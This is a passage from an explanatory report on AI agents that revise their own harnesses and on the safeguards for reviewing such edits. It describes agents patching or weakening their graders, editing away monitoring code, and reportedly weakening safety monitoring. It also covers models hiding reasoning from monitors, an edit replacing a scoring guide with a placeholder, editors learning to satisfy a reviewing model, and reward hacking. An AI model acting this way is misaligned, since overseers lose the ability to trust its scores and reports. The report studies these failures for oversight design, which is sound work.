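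AIDE² also changed part of its own evaluation. A scoring program for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a broken test, which seems right. However, an agent with enough access to repair its grader may also be able to weaken it. Either change could raise the score, so someone has to inspect the change itself.

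### Whether people can still follow the repairs

Ought hoped that people could follow the steps of automated work like this. Harness optimisation leaves code and prompts that people can read but may not easily understand. Srikanth and colleagues describe their discovered agents as complex and difficult to interpret, and say it is unclear which parts improve performance. One part was a rule meant to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck. When they replayed the rule on finished runs, it had never changed the agent's choice.

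Better tools can help people inspect an agent. Hutter and Pradel gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates two failed runs, each caused by a bug in the agent's program, and 12 minutes to find each bug. Half used AgentStepper, and the others searched the ordinary logs. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from these tasks because of previous experience with the agents. The other five AgentStepper users found the bug in six of ten attempts, compared with two of 12 for those using the logs.

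One bug kept the agent's changes from reaching the code, although the tool reported success. AgentStepper shows the code changes after each step, so its users could see that nothing had changed. On a separate set of questions about what an agent had done, the group using AgentStepper scored almost the same as the group without it (67% versus 64%).

Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on both bug tasks, but the groups were too small to give much confidence in it. On each task, three of the five participants using AgentStepper succeeded, compared with one of the six without it. If the tool made no difference, a split at least that unlikely would occur about 24% of the time.

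The study also tested an easier task than reviewing a self-revising agent. Each participant examined one run of a program people had written, whereas a reviewer of a self-revising harness must also understand how the program changed between runs. Another language model writes AgentStepper's short descriptions of each event, so a reviewer who reads only those may miss something they leave out.

The model's written reasoning offers another way to check its diagnosis. Korbak and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying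 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. In testing, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

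If an editing model can work out a diagnosis without writing down the steps, the explanation it gives for its edit may not describe how it reached that diagnosis. The explanation can still help a reviewer decide what to test, but it isn't proof of the cause.

Self-repair adds a more direct problem because the harness often contains the code that records and restricts what the agent does. AgentStepper, for example, depends on five to seven calls inserted into the agent's program. An agent that can edit all of that program could remove them, perhaps while cleaning up code that seemed unnecessary. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Logs and monitoring code should therefore be kept outside the files the agent is allowed to change.

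### What each safeguard would catch

No single safeguard covers all of these failures.

| Safeguard | What it would catch or prevent | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | Edits that weaken or delete a test | A lookup table of test inputs; words chosen to please a judge |
| Held-out regression suite | Edits that break other tasks or fit only the visible ones | A needless guard that changes no result; errors in the answer key |
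| Reversible edits | Permanent damage to files | Faults that nobody notices; emails, payments and other outside effects |
| Separate checker | Invented failures, if it has to verify the evidence | A persuasive explanation; mistakes that checker and editor share |
| Human approval | A missing rule, an unjustified change or a broken prompt | Subtle interactions; more changes than people have time to read |

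A regression suite matters because editing models, including the one in AHE, are poor at predicting what they will break. To be useful, the suite has to be large enough to include an affected task. If an edit breaks a fraction p of all tasks, a random suite of n tasks includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an edit breaks 5% of tasks, the chance that a test suite includes at least one broken task is 34% with eight tasks, 62% with 19 and 95% with 59. These figures assume that broken tasks always fail and that the others always pass. Real agents are less consistent, so the suite also needs to be run more than once.

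Many of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases. On the largest, which had 19, a revision raised the pass rate by 10.5 percentage points, close to the 11.1-point gain on the cases the optimiser could see. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could alter the score by one case.

A test suite that helps to choose the edits can't also provide a fair final measurement, as with the second set of tasks in Self-Harness. Wahi's system keeps an edit if the pass rate stays the same or rises, so it would accept a guard against an imaginary failure. Self-Harness protects better against this by requiring an improvement. It also tests edits separately, so a useless edit can't be accepted just because it was tested alongside a useful one. When results are noisy, though, a useless edit will sometimes seem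 to help.

Wahi also divides the work among several models. One diagnoses the failures, another drafts the edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews it. None of them can apply the edit; a coordinating agent does so only after both the fixed checks and the Teacher approve it. The Teacher cannot overrule a fixed check that rejects an edit.

In about 50 rounds of revision, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

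- Six edits lowered the pass rate when the system ran them.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands that it shouldn't have used.
- Two contained too many examples.
- One replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder.
- One involved an agent that passed a canary case.

The Teacher approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that reduced a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. A second model can look for copied examples or narrow rules, but it can't reliably predict the program's behavior from the text of an edit. The editor gets up to three attempts and sees the objections to each, so it may also learn how to satisfy the Teacher without improving the edit.

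The total of 13 somewhat overstates what the automatic checks achieved. The two edits with too many examples may have followed the editor's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one. Wahi also writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder. The placeholder case supports human approval, since anyone reading the change would have seen that the scoring guide was gone. A reviewer who knew the law would also have had a good chance of noticing that the tax rules were gone.

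Human approval works best if the reviewer sees the failed run, the change and the test results together. An explanation of the change is weak evidence on its own, as the confident accounts of rule violations in *Phantom Guardrails* show.

### The case for delegating repairs

Handing repairs to a model can still make a system easier to supervise than the alternatives. Training changes a large set of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read those changes as a list of decisions. An edit to a harness is text or code, so a reviewer can compare it with the previous version, test it separately and remove it if it does harm, as AHE's separate Git commits allow.

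The edits may also be short compared with the testing they require. In Wahi's largest revision run, diagnosing the failures, drafting the edit and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 English words, which a person can read in an hour. Running the evaluation used about 45 million tokens. Nobody could read the full evaluation record, so it makes sense to let models search it and have people examine the resulting change.

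Human repairs are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Ought's developers read their traces carefully, yet two of their edits to the adherence program made it less accurate than the new selector alone. The agent that people developed over two years met the definition of reward hacking in 39% of the kernel tests, slightly more often than the final version of AIDE². Human and model repairs both need testing, and a model can test many more of its edits than a person would have time to.

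Much of the advantage in auditing disappears if changes accumulate faster than people can understand them. People can inspect each of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites, but the researchers still can't tell which parts of the final agent matter. Wahi's system normally limits each round to two changed instructions and one new example. This may slow the search, but it keeps each change small enough to review and leaves only a few possible causes to check if performance falls.
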